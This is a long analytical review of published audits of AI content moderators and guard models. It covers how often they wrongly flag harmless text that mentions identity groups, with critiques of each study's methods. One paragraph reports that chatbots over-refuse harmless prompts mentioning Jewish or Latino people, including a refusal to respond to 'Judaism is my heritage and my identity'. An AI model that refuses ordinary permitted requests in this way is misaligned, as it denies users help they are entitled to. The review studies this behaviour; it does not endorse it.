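Proebsting and colleagues stress that dominant groups are affected too. On traditional data, Llama Guard's ratio was highest for white people and almost the same for non-white people. The gap was much larger for religion. Llama Guard flagged harmless text about non-Christians at about twice the overall rate, and about Christians at less than three quarters of it. The gap between LGBT and straight people was smaller.

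The content of the comments helps explain the result for race. People rarely mention that someone is white unless race is the subject, and online comments on race are often angry. The team read 50 of each system's supposed mistakes on the traditional data and sorted them by theme, placing some texts under more than one. Politics came up in 42 of the texts OpenAI's endpoint flagged, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's.

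Many of the texts supposedly flagged by mistake were also hostile to some group. The team found biased speech about a named group in 23 of the 50 texts flagged by OpenAI's endpoint, 18 by Llama Guard and nine by Claude. For example, Llama Guard flagged a comment accusing "Cultural Marxist" immigration supporters of trying to eliminate Europeans by bringing in people "who can't stop having kids". The dataset labels that comment acceptable, but Llama Guard's policy prohibited derogatory statements about people's origin or religion, so the flag was arguably correct.

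If all 18 of those Llama Guard texts deserved a flag and the sample is typical, the system's actual false positive rate on traditional data would be closer to 14% than 20%. The ratio for white people would probably also fall, since such comments often mention them. But a sample of 50 is too small to recalculate the ratio for each group.

Jigsaw's labels record whether readers found a comment toxic, but Claude's prompt also told it to block conspiracy theories. Blocking a politely worded conspiracy theory would therefore count as a false positive, even though Claude had followed its instructions.

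Other flags were plain mistakes. Llama Guard flagged a demand that US Soccer fire its coach and ban three players for life. It also flagged a comment asking whether Jesus had been wrong to call Peter, a married man, as a disciple. Neither comment attacks a group, and the second is an ordinary religious argument.

### What the regression adds

A comment can be about Muslims, women and white people, and simple ratios count it under each tag. Proebsting and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each system to estimate how strongly each tag was associated with wrong flags when the other tags stayed the same. The regression also adjusted for text length, the collection the text came from and whether the tag rested on a slur or slang term.

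The published coefficients for Llama Guard imply that a non-Christian tag multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 5.4. Odds are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. The multipliers were 3.3 for white people, 2.4 for non-white people, 2.1 for women, 2.0 for LGBT people and 1.4 for men. The straight tag made no detectable difference, and the Christian and disability tags were associated with somewhat lower odds.

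The non-Christian tag was the only one associated with more wrong flags or higher scores in every system. Its multiplier was 3.1 for OpenAI's verdicts and 3.8 for Claude's. The association held in both collections of text for all three systems that returned verdicts.

However, the regression had no variable for a text's subject or tone. It can separate the effect of mentioning Muslims from the effect of mentioning women, but it can't separate either from the effect of an argument about immigration that mentions both. With more than half a million texts, even small effects can also be statistically significant. Claude's result for disability was significant, though the tag raised the odds of a wrong flag by only about 6%.

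### The mixture behind OpenAI's ratio of 5.05

OpenAI's endpoint has ratios above 1.5 for all nine groups in the generative-AI data, which looks like a penalty for mentioning any group. The mixture of sources probably explains part of this pattern. The counts in the appendix imply that the endpoint wrongly flagged about 14% of acceptable texts in OpenAI's own test set, 7% of film plots suitable for teenagers and only 0.3% of short television synopses with a similar rating.

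The groups are spread unevenly across those sources. Of the 784 texts tagged as about men, 384 came from OpenAI's test set, 330 were film plots and only 20 were short television synopses. Text about men would therefore have a high ratio in the combined data even if the endpoint treated men and everyone else alike within each source. Among the film plots alone, no group had a ratio above 1.64.

The tags for fiction are also odd. Films "about men" came partly from Wikipedia's categories for films about kings, princes, brothers, and fathers and children. The non-Christian films included those in its categories for Satanism and Voodoo, as well as Islam, Judaism and Buddhism. Horror or battle scenes in such plots could explain many of the flags. Of the 50 generative-AI texts that the team sampled from the endpoint's mistakes, 29 involved violence and 25 involved sex.

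Llama Guard's errors on fiction followed a different pattern. It wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the film plots but nearly 8% of the short television synopses. The researchers sampled 50 of its mistakes and found no violence, sex, hate, politics, religion or identity bias that might explain the flag in 34 of them. One synopsis was about two drivers who had to cooperate to win a race, and another was about a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings out of a park.

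Unlike OpenAI's ratio for men, Llama Guard's ratio of 2.35 for non-Christian text doesn't seem to come from the mixture, because the ratio was still 2.14 within the short television synopses. But the two Llama Guard ratios are based on only 36 and 14 wrong flags, respectively, so they are weaker evidence than the result for online comments.

### Is Perspective fairer than the newer systems?

Proebsting and colleagues say that Perspective, the oldest system in the audit, performed best. They credit Jigsaw's long work on the problem and say the result suggests that other companies could do better. Each system's highest ratio seems to support them.

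| System | Basis of the ratio | Highest ratio, traditional | Highest ratio, generative-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Median scores | 1.58 (LGBT) | 1.22 (men) |
| Google | Median scores | 1.20 (non-Christian) | 3.58 (non-Christian) |
| OpenAI | Median scores | 3.26 (non-Christian) | 1.88 (women) |
| OpenAI | Flags | 2.19 (non-Christian) | 5.05 (men) |
| Llama Guard | Flags | 2.33 (white) | 2.35 (non-Christian) |
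| Claude | Flags | 1.97 (white) | 2.96 (men) |

However, Perspective's ratios use median scores, while Llama Guard's use false positive rates, and OpenAI's results show that the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the generative-AI data, the score ratio was 0.57 and the flag ratio 4.35 for non-Christian text, compared with 0.25 and 1.64 for LGBT text. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the endpoint favoured these texts.

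The published ratios, 1.58 for Perspective and 2.33 for Llama Guard, therefore don't establish that Perspective is fairer. A comparison of false positive rates at matched thresholds might still show that it is.

A comparison with OpenAI's scores is fairer, and Perspective has the lower maximum in both collections, but the ratio depends on how a service spreads its scores.

Perspective also had clear problems. In the regression, an LGBT tag was associated with a score 0.14 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and on artificial sentences in which only the identity term varied, its LGBT ratio reached 3.6. The team also read 50 of the harmless comments that Perspective scored highest. Many contained swearing that insulted nobody, such as the tweet "I feel like a whole new bitch with bangs". A system can therefore score identity tags fairly evenly and still penalise people whose everyday speech includes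 swearing.

Google's figure of 3.58 needs caution for a different reason. The company's service scores text on topics such as health, finance, and religion and belief, as well as on insults and violence. The audit used the highest score in any category, and non-Christian text scored especially high on religion and belief. Text about a film on Islam should score high in that category, and a high score there suppresses speech only if a customer chooses to block the subject.

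### Different groups, different reasons

The flagged categories differed by group. With Llama Guard, text about non-Christians had a high ratio for violence and hate in both collections, and text about LGBT people had a high ratio for sexual content. Disability-related text stood out for self-harm. Text about white and non-white people had high ratios for violence and hate in the traditional data but not in the film and television data, which fits the idea that many of those flags came from arguments about race.

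Overall, Llama Guard flagged harmless disability-related text less often than average, with ratios of 0.64 and 0.56. Self-harm flags must be too rare to raise the overall rate much. An operator who checked only that rate would see no problem, but a support forum that relied on the self-harm category could lose a disproportionate number of posts by disabled people about their own lives.

Proebsting and colleagues attribute these patterns to stereotypes and associations in text. An association between LGBT people and sex is a plausible explanation, although text about straight people was also more likely than other text to be flagged as sexual. Some of the straight-tagged films came from a list of romantic comedies, so their plots may have had more sex in them.

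Moderators could be flagging text about disability as much because of its subject matter as because of any stereotype. The disability tag covers mental-health conditions such as depression, and people who discuss them sometimes discuss self-harm. Moderators can still badly misjudge these discussions. OpenAI's endpoint, for example, flagged a message that urged someone who had cut themselves to see a doctor and ended by saying that things could get better.

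The separate categories make the audit more useful to an operator than a single toxicity score would be, because they show where the errors occur. If a guard model marks posts about Islam as hateful, the operator can add an explanation or examples to the hate category, or send those flags to human reviewers.

### Three guard models on web text

Stranisci and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from a snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Developers usually clean such text first, so the researchers ran four common filters over it: two lists of banned words and two classifiers that detect toxic or abusive language. Between them, the filters flagged 72,659 sentences.

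The researchers then gave the sentences, one at a time, to three guard models of about eight billion parameters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B released with the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" answers as unsafe, so its flag rates are higher than they would be if only its "unsafe" answers counted.

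The team identified whom a sentence mentioned by searching for words describing gender and nationality. For named people, it looked up gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database. A sentence about an actress's new film could therefore count as a mention of a woman even if her gender was irrelevant. The table includes one of the four filters, a list of sexual words used to clean training data.

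| Group mentioned | Sexual-word blocklist | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
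| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The rate was 1.8 times as high for Llama Guard 3, 1.5 times for MD-Judge and 1.6 times for Qwen3Guard. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues write that all three guards were more sensitive to non-binary people than to men, but in their own table, Llama Guard 3 flagged mentions of the two groups at almost the same rate, and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often.

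Like those in Davidson's study of tweets, these are flagging rates rather than false-positive rates, because nobody labelled the 72,659 sentences as harmless or harmful. If the sentences about transgender people came more often from pornographic pages, even a perfectly accurate guard would flag them more often.

This concern is serious because of how the researchers chose the sentences. They compared only sentences that a filter had flagged, and the sexual-word list accounts for 76.8% of the transgender mentions but 48.5% of the cisgender ones. The list can respond to identity only through the words on it, yet its gap of 1.6 to 1 is about the same as the guards' gaps. Ordinary sentences about transgender people, such as a report of an election result, would mostly have passed the filters and so been left out.

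The guards also flagged far less of the web text that had passed all four filters. Each guard marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of these 257,210 sentences as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4.2%. These low rates suggest that Llama Guard 3 wouldn't flag 38% of ordinary posts about transgender people. Breaking the results down by identity would better show how the guards treat everyday mentions of each group.

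### Agreement with a list of sexual words

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between the systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The sexual-word list had a kappa of 0.249 with Llama Guard 3, 0.498 with MD-Judge and 0.504 with Qwen3Guard. The guards agreed only weakly with the other three filters, including the list of slurs.

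MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard matched the word list more closely than they matched Llama Guard 3. Their kappas with Llama Guard 3 were 0.340 and 0.301, respectively, and their kappa with each other was 0.604. Matching the word list doesn't prove that they work like one, since a guard that understood every sentence would still often agree with a list of sexual words when judging pornography.

Llama Guard 3 may differ from the others partly because of its policy. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, 34.7% of its unsafe verdicts were for intellectual property and 33.9% were for privacy. Meta built the model to judge conversations, in which a user might ask a chatbot for a pirated book or someone's home address. The two categories make less sense for isolated sentences from public web pages, such as fragments of articles or advertisements.

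This mismatch could also affect the results for identity groups. If a sentence about a transgender woman gives her name and medical history, Llama Guard 3 might flag it for privacy instead of hate or sexual content. The group rates combine all categories, so they can't show how often this happened.

### The rate for Central Americans

Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. If these figures are right, the gap would be one of the largest in any audit of a moderator. The published percentages imply at least 400 sentences mentioning Central Americans, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap.

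These sentences may come from a small number of web pages. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of them, while the toxicity classifier that ships with the Dolma training corpus flagged only 8.1% and the slur list 0.2%. Ordinary writing about a region's politics, football and travel is unlikely to contain a sexual word in nearly every sentence. A few escort directories or pornographic sites that repeat a nationality hundreds of times could easily produce this pattern.

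Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many documents the sentences came from. They calculated confidence intervals for the group rates as if every sentence were independent, although they resampled whole documents when estimating agreement between systems. Resampling documents for the group rates too, or counting each site only once, would show whether the result depends on a handful of pages. Until then, the 95.9% rate is weak evidence of how Llama Guard 3 would treat a post by someone from Honduras.

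### What the annotators would have kept

To check which flags were mistakes, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman, review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guards flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

Some of their decisions show obvious errors in automated flagging. They would have kept a flagged film review that praised an African-American drag queen as one of the most compelling characters, and a sentence about a Black woman who sang openly about sexual pleasure in the early 1970s.

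But 91.3% is not the guards' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, and such sentences are harder than average. They also asked the students whether they would remove the document from training data, given the harm that keeping or removing it might cause, whereas a guard model classifies whether a text violates a policy. For example, one student wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. All three guards had marked it unsafe, which would be correct under the policy of a platform that bans sexual advertising.

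The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. The kappa is much lower because both usually chose to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. Together, these figures imply that both students chose removal for only about 9% of the 500 sentences. With so few removals, almost any system that flagged a large share of the sample would have appeared wrong most of the time.

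Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of views on harm, and describe the exercise as a first pass. The exercise supports the modest conclusion that guard models flag many sentences that two careful readers would keep in a training corpus. It doesn't show that the mistakes affect transgender people or women more than other groups, because the paper doesn't break down the 91.3% by group.

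### Evidence on other guard models

Neither audit tested Llama Guard 4, and few studies report results by identity group for other recent guards. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset of safety tests based on written policies, reports false positive rates for Llama Guard 4 and for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, but it sorts them by type of risk in fields such as law. A high rate in law could come from harmless legal questions that mention no identity group, so these rates don't show whether the guards wrongly flag text about particular groups.

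*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and the nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, and several general-purpose models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmless. The guards wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the areas their developers say they cover. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model, showed an extreme form of the same trade-off, wrongly flagging only 10% of harmless items but missing 54% of harmful ones.

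One of the seven benchmarks, ToxiGen, consists of statements about social groups. Hu used about 100 of these statements that human raters had judged harmless. That is enough to detect a guard that flags most mentions of identity, but too few to compare a dozen groups.

Chatbots that refuse harmless requests offer a rough parallel. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people, its two highest rates for any group. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that its answer might offend someone. The high refusal rate for Jewish people resembles the high ratios for non-Christian text in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, but these models were not guards, and refusing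 to answer is a different task from labelling text.

There is also evidence that comparing groups using different texts exaggerates the role of identity. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four general-purpose models as prompted moderators and found that gaps in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when every group appeared in the same sentences. Guard models might behave differently, but neither of the two main audits used the same wording for every group in its headline results.

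As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable breakdown by identity group for Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI that applies whatever policy an operator writes. A single set of ratios wouldn't be enough for gpt-oss-safeguard, since the model could treat a group's posts differently under different policies. Operators would need to test it with the policy they plan to use.

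## Does a sentence get the same verdict when the group it names changes?

A sentence often gets a different verdict when the group it names changes. In 2025, three research teams reported tests of commercial services and general-purpose models, and found that the size of the shift depends on the moderator and the group. Two of the teams kept the sentence fixed and changed only the group. This avoids a weakness of the guard-model audits, where texts about different groups also differed in subject and tone. The third team compared separate comments about each group and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's endpoint.

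### Identity swaps in five services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation service. The OpenAI and Google services run on large language models (Google's on PaLM 2). Amazon and Microsoft disclose little about their services.

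For the swap test, the team listed 34 words for eight marginalised groups and paired each with a word for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", "Muslim" with "Christian" and "woman" with "man". They put both words into the same sentence and compared the scores:

Swap score = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

A negative swap score means the service rated the marginalised version as more hateful. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, so the swap score was −0.06. The counterfactual gap described earlier would be 0.06 for the same pair and would not show which version scored higher.

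The team built 25,738 pairs from the artificial sentences in Dixon's study and 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of short posts that people had labelled for hate. In both sets, all five services rated LGBTQIA+ terms as more hateful than their counterparts. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+".

The effects for women and Black people were small. Latinx terms mostly scored lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest bias against Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's appeared the least biased overall.

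The results for race depend on a questionable baseline. "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33, higher than the same sentence about Black people (0.31), Latinx people (0.24) or Asian people (0.21). A sentence celebrating whiteness can resemble a white-pride slogan, so a high score may be reasonable, but using it as the baseline makes every other racial group look well treated. Some pairs are also mismatched. The team replaced "trans" with "straight", which changes a gender identity to a sexual orientation.

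The HateXplain pairs also contain few harmless sentences about some groups. The dataset labels 97% of the 4,140 Muslim pairs as hateful, leaving about 120 to test for over-moderation. There were only 31 disability pairs, too few for any conclusion.

A swap test can't detect a moderator that over-flags both groups in a pair, which may have happened with Google's service. In a separate test on 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, the service flagged 385. Hartmann and colleagues expected a similar bias against Muslims in the swap test but didn't find it. One possible explanation is Google's "religion and belief" category, which also distorted its results in the nine-group audit. If that category produced the flags, the word "Christian" would have raised the score as much as "Muslim" did, and swapping them would have changed nothing.

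### Which words raise the score?

To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words in a text. The software hides some of the words, gets a new score from the service and repeats this with other words hidden. A word's contribution is how much the score rises, on average, when that word is restored.

Suppose a service scores the phrase "gay teachers" at 0.60, "gay" alone at 0.50, "teachers" alone at 0.10 and a blank at 0.05. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.45 when the text is blank and by 0.50 when it already contains "teachers", so the word's contribution is the average of the two, 0.475. The same calculation gives "teachers" 0.075, and the two contributions add up to the full difference between 0.60 and 0.05. A 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of hidden words, so the software estimates the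 averages from a sample. The team still needed over a million queries, even though it analysed only the services' mistakes.

The words that contributed most to OpenAI's endpoint flagging harmless statements included "gay", "muslim", "chinese", "christians" and "kill". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful statements that the services did not flag.

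These lists help explain the mistakes, but the swap test is better evidence of how much an identity term matters on average. Many of the statements came from ToxiGen, where almost every sentence is about a social group, and the team didn't run SHAP on the harmless sentences that the services had correctly passed. "Muslim" may have raised the scores of those sentences too, but not enough to reach the threshold.

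Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives alongside the SHAP results and sorted each error by its likely cause. The table shows some of the results for the false positives.

| Type of text wrongly flagged | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
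| Slur used without hate | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Hateful after all, in the coders' view | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting it. A moderator that reacts to the quoted words will penalize the person objecting to them. The 9% for Amazon is the share of its sampled mistakes that involved counter-speech. The audit didn't measure how much of all counter-speech Amazon flagged.

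Reclaimed slurs and slurs used without hate are hard to tell apart from a single post, so the two rows are more informative when added together. Their sum is between 20% and 23% for every service except Google's. Perspective therefore had no clear advantage on slurs, even though its figure for reclaimed slurs was zero and OpenAI's was 10%. However, mistakes of the old "I am a gay man" type made up a far smaller share of Perspective's errors.

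### Coded attacks that get through

Services that rely on identity terms and slurs should have trouble with implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language instead. For example, one ToxiGen statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the services on two collections of such text. A language model wrote most of ToxiGen, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists of real posts that people annotated for implied stereotypes. Half of each test set was hateful.

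| Service | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12.9% | 25.1% | 51.9% |
| Google | 50.3% | 22.4% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI | 9.0% | 53.4% | unclear |
| Microsoft | 32.0% | 42.0% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 21.8% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's published error rates on ToxiGen, 5.6% and 33.2%, imply an accuracy of about 81% on balanced data, but the accuracy published with them is 70.3%. At least one of these figures is wrong, so the SBIC results are safer to rely on. On SBIC's real posts, OpenAI's endpoint missed over half of the hateful ones, about as many as Perspective. Google missed the fewest, but only because it flagged half of the harmless posts.

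The coders attributed between 19% and 28% of each service's sampled misses to implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% used an unfamiliar name for the target, such as a misspelled or less common slur. The coders found no hate in about a tenth of the sampled misses, contrary to the dataset's labels, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

### How far was OpenAI ahead?

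To compare the services without relying on their thresholds, Hartmann and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. A service that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. (This is a different measure from the precision-recall area that Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard.)

| Test set | OpenAI | Perspective | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
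|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.873 | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.665 | 0.522 |
| SBIC | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| ToxiGen | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| Civil Comments | 0.869 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.817 | 0.674 |

OpenAI's endpoint led on three of the four sets, beating Perspective by between 0.04 (ToxiGen) and 0.17 (HateXplain). On Civil Comments it trailed both Perspective and Amazon by about 0.10, though that set may overstate how well those two perform. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, published the comments. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected in *Watching the Watchers*, a 2024 pilot for the audit, that Amazon had trained on them too.

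OpenAI's service was modestly better than the older ones at ranking unfamiliar text. Its use of a large language model can't be the whole reason, since Google's service also uses one and came last on every set.

The ranking also shows that OpenAI's 53.4% miss rate on SBIC was partly due to its threshold. A lower threshold would catch more coded attacks but also produce more false positives.

### Both errors for the same group

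A single service can wrongly remove harmless text about a group and leave up attacks on it. Suppose a service removes text that scores above 0.5. It gives 0.6 to "My gay neighbours won the quiz" and 0.3 to an insinuation that "people like them" shouldn't teach children, so it removes the harmless sentence and leaves up the attack. No threshold corrects both errors, because the harmless sentence scores higher and any threshold low enough to catch the attack also removes it.

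Hartmann and colleagues tested Microsoft's moderation service on a mixture of ToxiGen statements, half about LGBTQIA+ people and half from the whole dataset. Its area under the curve was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.86 on the same mixture, but it still gave "gay" higher scores than "straight" in harmless sentences and missed many coded attacks.

For other groups, the main error is failing to flag hate. Most services missed a large share of attacks on disabled people, and several did the same for Asian and Latinx people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of hate against these groups. The same shortage would explain why Latinx terms raised scores so little in the swap test. In Dixon's study, the opposite imbalance, a surplus of hateful examples, caused over-moderation.

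### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, covered more groups and more recent systems. They compared Perspective, the OpenAI and Mistral moderation endpoints, and four general-purpose models prompted to act as moderators (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

The researchers generated over 1.3 million sentences from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most ended with one of 70 additions, which ranged from vague calls for action to explicit incitement to violence. The groups included races, religions and disabilities, but also Boomers, anti-vaxxers, Nazis and people described by slurs. Because every group appeared with every combination of the other parts, any difference between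 two groups' averages must come from the group names.

The general-purpose models received a short prompt that asked for a verdict and a score from 1 to 10, with no definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes left out the definition to see how each model applied the term by default. They first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers were very similar across prompts. Prompt wording therefore probably explains little of the disagreement between models, at least for blunt sentences like these.

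Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Perspective. The systems scored attacks based on sexual orientation (0.822) and race (0.786) higher than attacks based on education (0.557) or on interests such as animal rights (0.500).

The averages for two groups show how the systems differ.

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | The same sentences about Christians |
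|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint nearly doubled its score when the target changed from a political label to a religion. That would fit a policy that protects religion but not political opinion. Mistral's endpoint scored both near the maximum, as if the hostile phrase alone were enough for a high score. A post calling "woke people" a plague could therefore stay up on one site and be removed from another, even if both had the same written rules.

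*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, repeats a warning that one dominant model's outlook could set moderation norms worldwide. In 2025, at least, the leading systems still disagreed substantially.

### The line between hateful and acceptable

A score and a verdict can each depend on the group. To separate them, Fasching and Lelkes estimated, for every system and group, the score at which the verdict changed. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the chance of a flag as an S-shaped curve:

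P(flag) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The decision boundary, −a ÷ b, is the score at which a sentence has a 50% chance of being flagged. If a system applied the same standard to everyone, the boundary would be the same for every group.

The Mistral and OpenAI endpoints use fixed cut-offs, which appeared to be 0.629 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI. But a fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because scores vary by group. OpenAI's average score for attacks on "woke people" was 0.417, just above the cut-off, while its average for attacks on Christians was twice as high.

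The general-purpose models' boundaries changed with the group named. Mistral Large's boundary was around 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A sentence it scored at 0.45 would usually count as hate speech if it was about Christians but as acceptable if it was about Asians. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the boundary fell to practically zero for the most severe anti-Black slur, so they flagged almost every sentence containing it.

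Some of these estimates are fragile. When a model flags nearly every sentence about a group, the regression has few unflagged sentences to fit, so the exact position of the boundary means little. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its boundary for slurs is based only on the sentences it did score. The prompt required the verdict before the score, so the boundary describes how the two answers tend to go together, not a cut-off the models use to reach a verdict.

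### Praise scored as hate

Fasching and Lelkes also tested 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", and 60,000 neutral ones. They report detailed results for the positive sentences. Most systems gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective gave them about 0.1.

A few groups with very high scores can pull up a system's average, so an average of 0.1 doesn't mean that the system flagged a tenth of the sentences. Mistral's endpoint, for example, scored praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, far over its cut-off. It's debatable whether flagging such praise is a mistake, since a platform may well ban glorifying hate groups. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same sentences at 0.02 to 0.03, so a platform with such a ban couldn't rely on that endpoint to enforce it.

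The scores for other groups are harder to defend. Mistral's endpoint averaged above 0.1 on praise for blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans, and Perspective's results for these groups were similar. Perspective also gave 0.596 to praise for "stupid people", presumably because of the word "stupid". Perspective had the lowest average of the seven systems on hateful sentences and one of the two highest on praise, so it tended to score hate too low and praise too high. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did best on praise.

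The systems' scores differed most on sentences with slurs. For positive sentences containing slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, because calling people great doesn't cancel a slur. If they are right, OpenAI's endpoint missed the hate speech almost every time. But a member of the group could write the same sentence affectionately, and then Claude's verdict would be wrong. The templates don't specify a speaker, so neither system's scores can be called correct.

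The study also did not include human judgements of the sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers have been comparing the systems with human perceptions in follow-up work. Until those results are available, the study provides much stronger evidence that the systems disagree than of which one is right.

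### Fairness gaps in ordinary comments

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, used existing comments instead of templates. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, and services from Google and Clarifai on Jigsaw comments that named a single identity, and on 1,147 comments from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums.

Their main measure was demographic parity:

Parity gap = |share of minority-group comments flagged − share of majority-group comments flagged|

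A second measure, conditional statistical parity, is the same calculation restricted to comments that a separate classifier judged negative towards the group. The restriction is meant to prevent a difference in tone from looking like bias. The ideal gap is 0 for both measures.

OpenAI's endpoint had the largest gaps and Google's service the smallest. For OpenAI, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Sexual orientation was the worst category for all four services. When comments named a gender as well, OpenAI's gap rose to 17.1 points for sexual orientation and 10.4 for ethnicity. An audit that examines one identity at a time could therefore miss some of the disparity.

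This seems to contradict Hartmann and colleagues, who found OpenAI's endpoint the least biased and Google's service the least reliable. Most of the conflict probably comes from the use of demographic parity, which, like the ratios in Davidson's study, ignores whether the flags are correct. If 20% of comments about gay people are abusive but only 5% of comments about straight people are, a perfect moderator has a gap of 15 points, more than OpenAI's 13.2. A service that flags nearly everything has almost no gap. Google's service flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did, so its near-perfect parity is weak evidence that it is unbiased. The random classifier that Achara and Chhabra used as their example of fairness also scores well because the measure ignores correctness.

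Like the counterfactual gap, these gaps have no direction. The disability result is especially easy to misread because it compares comments about physical disabilities with comments about other disabilities, not with comments about people without disabilities.

The threshold also affected these results. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as flagged at a score of 0.5 for the three services other than OpenAI's. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew.

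### Same message, different wording

A moderator should also give the same verdict when only the wording changes. To test this, Achara and Chhabra translated one sentence of each comment into German and back, which changes little, and separately had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the whole comment. They then measured how much the overall share of flagged comments changed. The ranges below cover their five sets of comments.

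| Service | Change after back-translation (points) | Change after GPT-3.5 rewrite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7–5.7 | 20.1–31.8 |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6 | 7.3–14.4 |
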